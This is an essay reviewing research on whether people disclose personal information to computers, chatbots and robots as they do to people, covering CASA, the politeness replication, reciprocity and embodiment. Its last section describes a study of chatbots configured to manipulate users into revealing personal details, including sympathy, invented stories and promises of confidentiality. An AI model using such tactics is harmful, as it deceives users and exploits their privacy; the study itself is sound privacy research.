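# Embodiment and Self-Disclosure to Machines: Testing the Media Equation on What People Tell AI Assistants

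## What the Media Equation predicts about disclosure

The Media Equation is the thesis that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. The name comes from *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book by the Stanford communication professors Reeves and Nass that brought together their experiments. Researchers have since applied the thesis to chatbots, voice assistants and robots. Psychologists call talking about oneself self-disclosure, and if the thesis holds, people should disclose to machines much as they do to each other.

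Someone who drinks wine to get to sleep and has begun to worry about the drinking could type this to a chatbot, say it to a smart speaker, or tell a robot or a nurse in a clinic. Patients often hold things back from clinicians. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey of 4,510 patients, about 70% of whom said they had withheld something, according to PSNet's 2019 summary. According to a University of Utah account of survey work led by Levy, 40 to 47.5% of respondents had hidden at least one of four serious threats from a clinician, and over 70% of those gave embarrassment, or fear of being judged or lectured, as the reason. Would the person worried about drinking be as guarded with the chatbot, speaker or robot as with the nurse, and would it matter that the robot has a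 body while the chatbot has only words?

### The thesis in its authors' terms

Reeves and Nass summarize their thesis as "media equal real life", and they reject most of the qualifications a reader would want to add. In their laboratory, plain text on a black-and-white monitor was enough to make people polite to a computer, and a human voice made them no more polite. They found the effect in every group they tested, including technology experts. They write that "thinking will not make it go away", but they grant that people can overcome the response by thinking, as a frightened cinema-goer does by repeating that it's only a movie. This takes effort, tends to fail when people are tired, and does not last. Their claim is therefore a little narrower than it sounds, namely that knowing a machine is a machine does not by itself stop the response.

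Reeves and Nass offer an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed to distinguish people from imitations, and the safe rule was "When in doubt, treat it as human". To test whether people treat computers socially, they took established findings about how people treat one another and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. By 1996 they had thirty-five studies, on television and pictures as well as computers.

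The part of this work that deals with computers is called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. Its claim, as Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) put it in *Can computers be teammates?*, is that people behave as if computers warranted human treatment, while knowing that they don't. In their experiment, 56 students ranked twelve items for survival in a desert, exchanged views with a computer whose ranking differed from theirs by a fixed rule, and then ranked the items again. Telling students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer was enough to make them feel more like its teammates, think better of its information and move their final rankings closer to its own. Telling others only that they and a "blue computer" made up the "blue team" had no effect.

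No human teammate took part in that experiment. The comparison with human teams came from earlier studies, as is often the case with the substitution method. Used this way, the method can show that a computer affects people in the same direction as a person would, but not that the effect is as large. This distinction matters a great deal for disclosure. A weak reading of the Media Equation predicts that whatever makes people open up to each other will also make them open up to machines, while a strong reading predicts that they will open up to machines just as much.

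Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) explain in *Building a Stronger CASA* that people apply the scripts they learned with other people to machines without thinking about it. A script is a mental model of how a familiar kind of encounter goes. People do this only when the machine shows "enough" social cues, a threshold nobody has defined, and when they take the machine itself to be the source of its words. The second condition is easy to overlook when the subject is private information. Someone describing a symptom to a chatbot may be thinking of the company that stores the text, and if they hold something back for that reason, they aren't treating the chatbot as a person.

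Dourish, then at Apple's research laboratories, made a similar point in a review of *The Media Equation*. A reader who scrunches up an annoying newspaper and throws it away is not reacting to the newspaper as a social actor. Reeves and Nass could answer this for their own experiments, because no participant reported thinking about the programmer. It is far less clear whether that answer applies to an assistant that everyone knows a company runs.

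### What counts as disclosure

Disclosure has four measurable aspects, which can vary independently. Suppose the machine asks the worried person how they have been sleeping, and they answer, "I sleep about four hours a night. I drink two glasses of wine to get to sleep, and I'm ashamed of it, because my father drank."

The amount disclosed is 26 words, or the length in seconds if the person speaks. In the doctoral thesis *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being*, Laban (2023) records both, and also asks people how much they felt they had disclosed. The breadth of the answer is its range of topics, which are sleep, alcohol and the father. Its depth, or intimacy, is uneven, since most people would tell a colleague that they had slept four hours, while the father's drinking is private. Both details are descriptive because they report how things are, whereas "I'm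 ashamed of it" is evaluative because it reveals a judgement and a feeling.

Only an outside record can show whether an answer is truthful. If the person really drinks a bottle a night, the answer is still 26 words long, covers three topics and sounds confiding. Understating one's drinking is an example of what researchers call socially desirable responding, in which people over-report things like voting and exercise and under-report things like drug use. A machine that draws longer and more emotional answers may therefore be collecting less accurate ones, yet it would look like a success in a study that counts only words.

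### Bodies, and the feeling of company

Embodiment is the form in which an agent appears. The usual scale runs from plain text through voice and an on-screen face to a physical robot, but the order isn't always clear. Laban separates physical embodiment, or having a body in the world, from social embodiment, the postures, arm movements and facial expressions that people read in one another. A smart speaker has physical embodiment but almost no social embodiment. The reverse is true of an animated face on a screen, so neither is obviously more embodied.

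A body, a face or a voice supplies social cues, features that suggest a person. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, sort these cues into two classes. Primary cues are faces, gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and humanlike or animal-like shapes, and any one of them should be enough to make a machine seem like somebody. Secondary cues are language, size, movement and machine-sounding voices, none of which is enough alone.

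Embodiment is a property of the machine that a designer can specify, whereas social presence is the user's feeling of being with another social being. Researchers measure this feeling by questionnaire, and two people in front of the same robot may give quite different answers. Lombard and Xu prefer the phrase "medium-as-social-actor presence" because other authors have used "social presence" for the quality of a communication channel. They also point out that the feeling need not lead to any behaviour, so someone may feel that they have company and still say nothing.

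### Five predictions

Lombard and Xu complain that CASA was introduced without explicit, testable propositions. Five propositions about disclosure follow fairly directly from the work of its founders and their successors.

1. Equality. People tell a machine what they would tell a person in its place, with the same amount, topics, intimacy and truthfulness. This is the strong reading of the Media Equation applied to disclosure.

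2. Gradient. The more social cues a machine shows, and the more humanlike they are, the more people treat it as a person. Lombard and Xu make a version of this a formal proposition. There is a hint of it in the earlier work too: Griffin, in the textbook chapter *The Media Equation*, describes an experiment by Reeves in which viewers paid closer attention and reacted more intensely when a face on a television filled more of their view.

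3. Reciprocity. People tend to answer a disclosure with one of similar intimacy, so a machine whose script includes something personal about itself should get something personal back. Reeves and Nass write that "social means reciprocal" and that everyone expects reciprocity. They were discussing politeness, and the step to disclosure is an extension.

4. Concealment. People hide embarrassing facts from those whose judgement they fear. Laban traces the reluctance to shame and stigma, and gives patients in medicine and psychotherapy as examples. If a machine seems enough like a person, people should hide the same facts from it.

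5. Permanence. Familiarity does not weaken any of this. An automatic response with evolutionary roots should not wear off like a novelty, and the participants in Reeves and Nass's politeness experiments already used computers every day. Many of them wrote programs.

Permanence has the most direct evidence against it, though that evidence is mixed. Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011), in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, followed 25 people, nearly all women and aged 55 to 68, through about six weeks of daily sessions at home. In each session, participants talked for around ten minutes with an animated exercise counsellor on a computer screen, then got an optional question about how many minutes they had walked the day before. The counsellor asked thirteen people this question, and the other twelve saw it as text. A pedometer recorded their actual steps.

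People were more likely to log in after days when they had walked more, as one would expect if they disliked admitting to a lazy day. Over 40 days, that tendency grew in the group who answered the counsellor and faded in the group who answered text. By the end, walking made little difference to whether the text group logged in. Familiarity strengthened the social response in the counsellor group and weakened it in the text group, although the two versions differed only in the last question.

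The text group was more likely to answer the question, but the counsellor's group gave answers that correlated more closely with the pedometer readings (0.75, against 0.50). This is evidence against concealment, though not decisive, because people should have given more flattering figures to the more personlike questioner. The correlation would be the same if a whole group overstated its walking by the same proportion.

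Later studies have not settled the matter. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which children's social responses to robots declined over time, and a 2019 study in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months. They think decades of experience have given people separate scripts for dealing with machines, which people now apply as automatically as their scripts for dealing with each other. If so, people could go on responding socially to an assistant for years and still not respond as they would to a person.

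### Equality against gradient

The first two predictions cannot both hold without qualification. If people already treat a computer that only displays text exactly as they treat each other, then giving it a voice, a face or a body cannot make them treat it more like a person.

Shinozawa, Reeves and colleagues (2002) reasoned in *Robots as New Media* that if mediated life equals real life, a robot and a picture of that robot should have the same social and emotional effects. To test this, they had 72 people, half in the United States and half in Japan, answer questions about buying kitchen knives, nutrition and reading habits. Some sat with the robot, and the rest watched it on a television by live video.

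The robot's body made a difference, but in opposite directions in the two countries. Americans rated the experience as more pleasant with the robot than with its picture (6.41 against 5.57), while Japanese participants rated it slightly more pleasant with the picture (5.94 against 5.69). Americans felt more watched by the picture, and Japanese participants by the robot. Equality predicts no difference, and a simple gradient predicts the same difference everywhere, so the results fit neither well. However, the robot used a different speech synthesiser in each country, which complicates the comparison. Participants also answered by choosing between two buttons, so the experiment did not measure disclosure, though feeling watched might make people careful.

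Both predictions could hold if cues add up only until a machine has enough of them, after which more cues change nothing. Predictions for a chatbot then depend on where this threshold lies, and theorists disagree about that. Griffin quotes Nass's list of the ways computers resemble people: they use language, respond to earlier inputs, fill roles that people used to fill and produce human-sounding voices. Nass thought that even a few of these might be enough, and a text chatbot has the first three. Lombard and Xu treat language as a secondary cue, which does not guarantee a social response on its own.

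The Media Equation could also allow for an effect of embodiment if each machine is compared with the matching kind of human encounter. People may well disclose different things in a letter, on the telephone and face to face. If they tell a chatbot what they would tell a correspondent, and a robot what they would tell a visitor, then the equation holds and embodiment affects disclosure to machines exactly as much as it affects disclosure to people. Testing this would require human partners who type, speak or sit in the room, to match each level of embodiment.

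### Reciprocity against concealment

Predictions 3 and 4 both assume that people treat the machine as a person, but one implies more disclosure and the other less. Suppose the clinic robot's script includes a line about having bad nights too. Reciprocity might lead the person to mention the wine. But the more human the robot seems, the more the person may want to look respectable in front of it, and report one glass instead of two. Both could happen in the same answer, which would be longer and cover more topics but give a less accurate figure.

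Reeves and Nass report "good evidence" that people interviewed on sensitive topics are more likely to tell the truth to a computer than to another person. They mention it as one reason readers might doubt that anyone would be polite to a computer. For disclosure, it is a direct counterexample to equality, since people told the computer something they kept from the person. Laban suggests the same could happen with robots, because people regard them as objects and so might avoid some of the emotional barriers that stop people confiding in each other. On that account, the person with the wine tells the machine more because it is not a person.

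Dourish objected that the social rules in the book are very broad and ignore the context in which people act, which is a problem for predicting disclosure. Reciprocity and fear of judgement are both respectable findings about people, and replacing "person" with "computer" turns whichever one the researcher chooses into a prediction. Lombard and Xu make the theory even more permissive. They argue that people treat children, foreigners, strangers and friends differently, so a study in which people treat machines differently from humans does not refute it. That may be right, but a theory that loose would fit almost any level of disclosure. To make a testable claim, researchers have to specify which kind of person the machine is supposed to be like, and on what subject. Someone might tell a friend how much wine they drink, admit half of it to a nurse and tell an employer nothing, so "like a person"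 could mean any of the three.

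## Politeness to computers and its failed replication

Of the five predictions, permanence is the easiest to check, because researchers can rerun experiments from the 1990s and see whether people still behave the same way. Heyselaar (2023) reran the best-known experiment in the CASA programme in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. In the original, people rated a computer more highly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, as though to spare its feelings. Heyselaar did not find this effect.

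### Swapping a person for a computer

Reeves and Nass's method replaces a person with a computer in an existing psychology experiment. A researcher might start from the finding that people like those who praise them, even when they haven't earned the praise. Replacing "those" with "computers" gives the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. The researcher then tests this with a computer in place of the tutor who praised students in the original experiment. Fogg and Nass tested flattery this way in 1997, and Gambino and colleagues list it among the successes.

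The recipe assumes that a task means the same thing after the swap. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines a task for which this may not hold. Psychologists measure considerateness by offering someone three pens, say two blue and one black, and telling them that another person will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the next person a choice of colour. In earlier studies, people didn't show this consideration when a robot was to choose next, perhaps because a robot has no use for a pen. When Nientimp and colleagues used items that people had judged equally relevant to humans and robots, choices were more considerate overall than in the earlier studies, though not specifically towards a robot presented as humanlike.

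### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass illustrate the politeness rule they wanted to test with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask voters, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell Koch he was doing fine, but a newspaper pollster asking the same question would hear more complaints and a wider range of opinions. If people are polite to computers in the same way, a computer that asks about itself should get kinder and more similar answers than a different computer asking about it.

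*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) gives the fullest account of the experiment, and Heyselaar followed its script closely. The original participants were Stanford undergraduates, who each began with a tutoring session. The screen showed twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the student marked how much they already knew about the subject. To make the session feel like an exchange, the experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts to suit them from a stock of 1,000. In fact, everyone saw the same twenty in the same order.

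The students then took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions. The computer marked it, told every student that they had got eight right, and followed each question with praise for its own teaching, for example that "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made it clear that a favourable rating would be the polite response. The students then rated the tutoring and the scoring on a list of adjectives that included "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten did so on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical machine elsewhere, and ten on paper.

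Nass and his co-authors had removed almost anything that might suggest a person. The computer had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" where a person would say "I". Even so, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. The groups had ten people each and differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The answers also varied less on the same computer, with a typical spread of 2.0 for each adjective, against 2.5 on the different one. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because polite people tend to say much the same thing.

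The book describes a similar experiment with twenty-two people. Afterwards, all of them said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass also checked whether people were being polite to the programmer rather than the computer. Everyone who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness to that person would have raised both computers' ratings and left no gap between them.

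### Mindlessness

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain how people can be polite to a computer that they know has no feelings. People mindlessly apply a script from human encounters and ignore the signs that the computer isn't social. Similarly, a diner may answer a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too" out of habit, despite knowing that the waiter isn't about to eat.

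Anthropomorphism, the belief that an object has human qualities, differs from a mindless social response. Someone who rates a computer kindly because they think a low mark would hurt it is acting sensibly on a false belief, and would presumably stop if they learned the truth. Someone responding mindlessly never held that belief, so knowing the truth may not stop them. Nass and Moon also reject the idea that people respond socially on purpose, for example by playing along with the experiment.

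This makes the theory hard to test. Asking participants whether they were polite does not help, because the theory predicts that they will deny it. Negative results are also hard to interpret. Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies that challenged CASA did not establish whether participants were acting mindlessly. Some may have thought about what they were dealing with and deliberately treated it as a machine. The criticism is fair, but it could be made of any negative result unless researchers measure mindlessness separately.

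### Thirty years later

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, mostly women in their early twenties, at a Dutch university. Seventy-four rated the session on the computer that had taught them, and fifty-eight on an identical one next door. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7, with a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Answers given on the same computer were also no more alike, with a typical spread of 2.2 against 2.1 on the other one. Heyselaar chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap about a third as large as the original one, so a much smaller effect could have gone undetected.

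Heyselaar thinks the original effect depended on novelty. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers daily for e-mail and word processing, but a computer that taught, marked and commented was new to them. Heyselaar notes that children at first learn more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrinks after three weeks. Heyselaar sorts later CASA experiments by how new the technology was. The effect appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005, a robot asking for help in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa in 2020. It did not appear with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021.

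The sorting of technologies into new and familiar is not very convincing. Alexa had been on sale for years by 2020, and it is odd to count robots as new in 2016 and familiar five years later. In 2021, Nientimp and colleagues, including Heyselaar, recruited 32 people who had never interacted with a social robot. If such people count as used to robots, the novelty account can fit almost any result.

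Heyselaar also offers a rival explanation. People today may assume that all computers are connected through the cloud, so that whatever they type into the second machine reaches the first. If so, the participants were polite to both machines.

The raw scores fit this explanation well. The average on the same computer hardly changed in thirty years (5.6, then 5.7), while the average on the different computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had simply stopped being polite, the same-computer average should have fallen towards the lower, more candid one. This is only suggestive, because Dutch students in 2022 may just give higher ratings than Stanford students did. The paper questionnaire might have helped here, since people would not expect the computer to receive their answers on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper anyway.

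The difference between the two explanations matters for disclosure. If the novelty has worn off, people have stopped treating the desktop computer like a person, but if they assume that every machine is connected, they may still be treating it like a person who passes on what they say.

### Who still responds

In a later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, Heyselaar reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but that older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. She attributes the difference to familiarity and to younger people having become desensitized to social cues from computers. Familiarity would have to mean something like growing up with machines that talk back, rather than years of use, because many people in their forties have been using computers for longer than any 25-year-old has been alive.

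Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, also found that young adults gave the lowest ratings. They showed 1,530 American adults a system made to resemble an LLM. Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) rated it less humanlike, competent and conscious than older generations did. Generation Z also trusted it less and thought its answers were less accurate.

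However, participants who heard the replies as well as reading them found the system more humanlike and its answers more accurate than those who only read them, and Cohn and colleagues found no sign that this effect differed by generation. This is hard to reconcile with desensitization, since a voice should have less effect on people who have stopped noticing social cues. Young adults seem to start with a lower opinion of the machine but respond to a voice much as older adults do. Having the system call itself "I" instead of "The system" had no consistent effect, although CASA researchers usually count "I" as a social cue.

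These ratings measure what people think the system is like, which is anthropomorphism in Nass and Moon's sense. They do not show whether young adults behave less politely towards it, since someone could rate a chatbot as lifeless and still thank it.

### Scripts for machines

Gambino and colleagues wrote before Heyselaar's replication, but their proposal could explain its result. If people have built up separate scripts for machines, then a student who gives both computers 5.7 may still be following a social script, learned from years of rating apps and dismissing pop-up surveys. As evidence, Gambino and colleagues cite an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which a robot and a person worked from the same script. Participants reported feeling connected to the robot but found the person impersonal, which would be strange if they judged both by the same expectations. Gambino and colleagues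 also suggest that the scripts people learn with machines could lead them to treat each other like computers.

Novelty and machine scripts are both consistent with what Heyselaar found on a desktop computer in 2022, so that experiment can't be used to choose between them. The two explanations lead to different predictions when experienced users meet an unfamiliar kind of machine. If novelty produces the social response, people should be polite to the new machine at first and then gradually stop. If people have scripts for machines, they should treat the new one roughly as they treat the old ones.

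Following the same people for months would also help, as Gambino and colleagues recommend. If the social response comes from novelty, it should decline until it no longer matters which computer asks the question. A learned script should instead settle into a steady pattern that differs from how people treat each other but still depends on the machine's social cues. In Pfeifer and Bickmore's exercise study, the social response grew with an animated questioner and faded with text. That looks more like a script than like novelty wearing off, though the study was small.

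Distraction can also test whether people are acting mindlessly. If today's students are deliberately suppressing their politeness, which takes effort, distracting them should bring it back, but it should change nothing if they are following an automatic script for machines.

Nientimp and colleagues provide a little evidence on exposure. Their 32 participants kept Cozmo, a small toy robot, at home for three days and played with it for at least twenty minutes a day. By the end they saw it as more humanlike, the opposite of what one would expect if its appeal were wearing off. But they were no more considerate towards it when they repeated the pen task. Three days is too short to rule out a later decline, and the pen task was the version with items a robot can't use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see a machine as more human will treat it better.

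### When people think the partner is human

Like the teammate experiment, the politeness experiment had no human partner for comparison. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) made that comparison by changing only whether participants believed their partner was a person or a computer.

In the study, 130 students discussed the desert survival problem, the ranking exercise from the teammate experiment, by typing to a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room. Both groups received replies from the same table of scripted comments. Students who thought they were writing to a person wrote more (34.9 words per comment against 27.9) and spent longer on each comment (89 seconds against 72). Two coders who didn't know which student was in which group identified the group correctly from the transcripts 79%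 of the time.

The difference in how they related to the partner was much larger. The coders counted remarks that built or contested a relationship, including compliments, advice, sarcasm and self-disclosure, such as "I'm a vegetarian". Students who thought their partner was human made an average of 11.9 such remarks, compared with 2.8 for those who thought it was a computer. Assertive students responded to a bossy partner with nearly three hostile remarks on average when they thought the partner was human, but stayed calm when they thought the same lines came from a program.

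This is strong evidence against the equality prediction, at least for text in 2003, because the words on the screen were the same and only the students' belief about their partner differed. It is more compatible with the weak reading of the Media Equation, since students still made some relationship remarks to what they believed was a program. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that mindless habit may account for those remarks, and the wish to build a relationship for the additional ones made to a supposed person. However, self-disclosure was only one of eleven kinds of remark, and nobody had asked the students about themselves.

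*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 later experiments that compared human and machine partners, and pooled the results of 146, published between 2003 and 2024. It included only studies in which the machine did its job as well as the human partner. The table gives its results for the responses that bear most on politeness and disclosure. Hedges' g is an effect size similar to Cohen's d, and a negative value means that people showed less of the response to a machine than to a human.

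| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour (sharing, helping) | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement (acting morally, feeling guilt) | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.284 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

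People were clearly less generous towards machines than towards humans and felt less guilty about them, but they disclosed about as much to both. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the disclosure data are around eleven times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. They conclude that people value machines as much as humans for what they do, without valuing machines for their own sake.

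The disclosure figure calls for some caution because it comes from only nine studies and treats disclosure as a single response. It therefore doesn't measure whether people told machines the same things they told humans, or were as truthful. An average near zero could also result from two opposite effects, if some people hold back because a machine doesn't care about them and others open up because it won't judge them. The results varied moderately between studies, though no more than chance could explain.

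### What a white lie costs

The review suggests that considerateness and disclosure are separate, since considerateness drops sharply when the partner is a machine and disclosure does not. Politeness is a form of considerateness. People are polite for the other party's benefit, so if they decide that a computer has no feelings to protect, they no longer have that reason to be polite. They may tell a machine about themselves for different reasons, such as wanting advice, relief or an answer to their question, and they can want these whether or not they think anyone is there.

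Disclosure can also have higher stakes than politeness. Reeves and Nass remark that "being polite costs very little", and a student in their experiment lost nothing by giving the tutor a 6 instead of a 5. The student had no reason to stop and think, which made the experiment an ideal setting for a mindless habit. Someone who drinks wine to get to sleep has more to lose when a clinic's computer asks how much they drink. The honest answer may go into a medical record, and from there to an insurer or a disapproving doctor. People think before they answer a question like that, and thinking can override the social response. So even if Heyselaar had reproduced the original result exactly, we would have learned little about whether this person would mention the wine.

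Politeness might even make disclosure worse, since the polite students in the original experiment were less honest. If the person with the wine treats the clinic's computer the same way, politeness gives them another reason, besides fear of judgement, to understate how much they drink. Moon, who worked with Nass on the politeness experiments, tested disclosure directly by having a computer tell people something about itself before asking them personal questions.

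## Reciprocity when the machine discloses first

Moon's experiment tested the reciprocity prediction. In *Effects of Self-disclosing Agents*, Park calls reciprocity one of the most consistent findings in research on self-disclosure between people, and notes that people match each other in how much they say and how private it is.

### How people trade confidences

Strangers usually start with what they would tell anybody. In a 1973 book on how relationships develop, Altman and Taylor sorted personal information into layers. Age and home town are on the outside, attitudes and desires are further in, and fears, feelings and a person's view of themselves are at the core. Two people getting to know each other reveal deeper layers together. A question about guilt that would be offensive in the first minute may be welcome an hour later, when both have said a good deal about themselves.

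Disclosing something intimate too early tends to backfire. Park notes that someone who confesses a failing at a first meeting can seem badly adjusted, and the listener may like and trust them less for it. Confiding is also risky, so people prefer to confide in people they trust, and trust grows as both sides keep disclosing.

A computer can ask questions in the same order as a person and make disclosures of its own, but it risks nothing by making them. If people reciprocate because the other party has taken a risk, a computer's disclosures should have no effect. If they reciprocate out of habit, as the theory of mindlessness holds, even obviously trivial disclosures should lead them to disclose in return.

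### What Moon's computer said about itself

In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a computer interviewed people through text alone and told them trivial facts about its weight and performance before asking about their lives. People told this computer more than they told one that only asked questions, and they liked it better. Park reports a two- to threefold difference between the groups in how much they disclosed.

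Moon found that the order of the questions also affected whether people revealed intimate things. The interview began with casual questions and worked up to very private ones, because the order changes how appropriate an intimate answer seems. Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, adapted the questions for a simulated counselling session. Their version starts by asking the person's age and home town, moves on to what makes them furious and how they feel about death, and ends by asking them to describe the last time they were sexually aroused.

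In a second experiment, Moon found that an intimate exchange can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. This effect may be worth more to a company than the information they disclose.

Both groups answered a computer, so the result supports the weak reading of the Media Equation, but the comparison can't test the strong one.

Park objected that facts about hardware are a poor substitute for personal disclosure. The computer referred to itself as "this computer", so participants may have felt that somebody else was describing it to them. A computer's weight is also not comparable to a person's regrets, and every message about hardware reminded people that the machine had no self to disclose.

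But if hardware facts are such weak confidences, it is surprising that they drew any disclosure in return, and habit explains this better than a belief that the computer was confiding. The computer's use of the third person was probably deliberate, as it was in the politeness experiment. It is also unclear whether the pronoun matters much, since it made no consistent difference to the ratings that Cohn and colleagues collected.

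### How much, and how private

In 2006 Park replaced the hardware facts with things a person might say. One hundred students at two Seoul universities chatted with Clora, a program that appeared as a female avatar. Each student also picked an avatar, so that the screen looked like an ordinary chat. After some small talk about their studies and mood, Clora sent a message about itself in the first person. The students then chose three topics from a list of fifteen and wrote freely about them.

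Half of the participants had read shallow messages, such as that Clora would watch any kind of film and checked the web comics every morning. The other half had read deep ones. In one of these, Clora had forgotten to hand in a friend's papers and blamed an urgent errand, then learned that the friend had missed a competition after three months of preparation. Clora had still not owned up. Park also varied the length of the messages, with short ones averaging 94 characters and long ones 354.

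Two coders used a seven-point scale to rate how private the students' answers were. Students who had read a deep message scored about 4.6, against 4.0 for the others. Those who had read a long message wrote about 195 characters per topic, against about 152. Long messages did not draw deeper answers, nor did deep messages draw longer ones. A general warming to Clora would have raised both depth and length together, so the students seem to have matched the depth and length of the messages they read.

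The matching was rather weak, though. Clora's long messages were nearly four times the length of the short ones, but the students' answers grew by little more than a quarter. The students may also have used Clora's messages as a guide to what sort of answer the researcher wanted, rather than reciprocating. The experiment had no version of Clora that disclosed nothing about itself, so it can't show what the students would have written without an example.

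Students who had read Clora's deep messages liked and trusted it less, and had lower expectations of becoming close to it (about 2.7 on a five-point scale, against 3.1). The length of the messages made no difference to any of this. People react in much the same way to a stranger who confides too much, which supports the Media Equation. But in Moon's experiment the computer that disclosed got more information and was also liked more, whereas Clora got more private answers but was liked less.

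Park advised designers to keep an agent's first disclosures shallow, reasoning that people tell more to those they have come to trust. In *Social Response to Self-Disclosure of Agents*, a conference paper on the same hundred students, Park, Lee and Yoon explain that designers have reason to use disclosures because people regard direct personal questions as impolite, so a computer that simply asks may put them off. The experiment did not compare Clora's disclosures with a version of Clora that simply asked. Nearly twenty years passed before Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) made that comparison, using chatbots built on large language models, in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

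### Whether the story has to fit the machine

Clora's forgotten papers and friend were both invented. Kang and Gratch wanted to avoid the ethical controversy over giving a program a fictional human past, so they wrote a life story that a program could truthfully tell. Their animated interviewer, shown roughly life-size on a large screen, said before the question about death that a newer agent would probably replace it within a year or two. Before asking what people felt most guilty about, it mentioned that it sometimes crashed at the worst moment.

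They interviewed 171 adults from the Los Angeles area. A third heard a disclosure of this kind before all ten questions, and a third heard one only before the first three, which were the mildest. The rest heard a description of the coming question, which kept the interviews similar in length. The interviewer's behaviour also varied. It nodded in response to some people's speech, blinked and shifted but never nodded for others, and was only a voice for the rest. Coders then split the transcripts into single statements and scored them by Altman and Taylor's layers, with more points for deeper ones.

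The interviewer's disclosures had no effect on how many words people spoke or how much they revealed from the core layer. They did affect the intermediate layer of attitudes and desires, where people scored 33.2 when the interviewer disclosed throughout, 29.1 when it never did and 23.5 when it stopped after three questions. The first two scores are close given how widely individuals varied, so the clearest result is that people scored lowest when the interviewer started disclosing and then stopped. Kang and Gratch think this seemed unnatural. Reciprocity could also explain it, since the interviewer stopped confiding just as the questions became intimate, and people may have held back in return.

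People who heard nothing personal from the interviewer felt the most embarrassed (3.2 on an eight-point scale, against about 2.5 for the others) and reported the most negative feelings, yet they found it more likeable than people found the interviewer that disclosed throughout. Intimate questions seem to have been easier to face when the interviewer had also shared something personal, even though people did not give more of the deepest answers.

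The effect of the interviewer's disclosure depended on whether it had a body. When the nodding interviewer disclosed throughout, people's intermediate score reached 49.3, far above the average for any level of disclosure. With the voice alone, people revealed most (32.6) when it told them nothing about itself. Kang and Gratch suggest that people expect a back story only from something with a human figure. Only nineteen people took part in each combination, so the figures are rough.

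Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, theorists of online communication, predict instead in *From Perception to Behavior* that people will find a partner's first disclosure more intimate in text than face to face, and so will answer more intimately. If that applied to machines, a partner with few social cues should gain the most by disclosing. The bodiless interviewer gained nothing, but it used a recorded voice, and the prediction concerns text.

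A large language model can invent a story to suit each person it talks to, which was not possible in earlier experiments. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), Oh, Jung and colleagues had people discuss their worries about work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and analysed 170 of the conversations. One version of the chatbot had no character. Another could add generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". In the third, people described their worry and then chose one of five invented characters who had been through something similar, such as a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research.

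Another model rated the depth of each message. People replied to the generic chatbot with a deep disclosure 42.5% of the time after it had made one and 45.4% of the time after its other messages, so there was no sign of reciprocity. With the invented character, the figures were 62.0% and 24.9%.

That is a large gap, but it is a pattern within conversations, and the timing of the character's disclosures was not randomized. The character may have confided mostly when the user was already doing so. People who talked to it were also less likely to disclose after its ordinary messages than people who talked to the plain chatbot (24.9% against 37.7%). The character may therefore have changed the timing of people's disclosures more than the total amount.

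Oddly, the generic remarks failed even though facts about a processor had worked in 2000. Heyselaar's novelty account would explain the difference, because a computer that said anything about itself was a curiosity then. Plausibility would also explain it, because the computer in 2000 did have the weight and speed it described, whereas people know that a chatbot has not shared their feelings.

### Asking outright

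Zhan and colleagues studied the privacy threat from chatbots set up to collect personal information. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve chatbots, which combined four conversational styles with three models (two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from Mistral). The participants knew only that they would give feedback on a chatbot, and could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers told them the full purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

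In the ordinary style, the chatbot just made conversation. In the direct style, it openly asked for personal details. In a third style, it answered the user's question first and then asked for details, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. In the reciprocal style, it did the same but also sympathised, told short stories about other people in similar situations, avoided judging and promised confidentiality.

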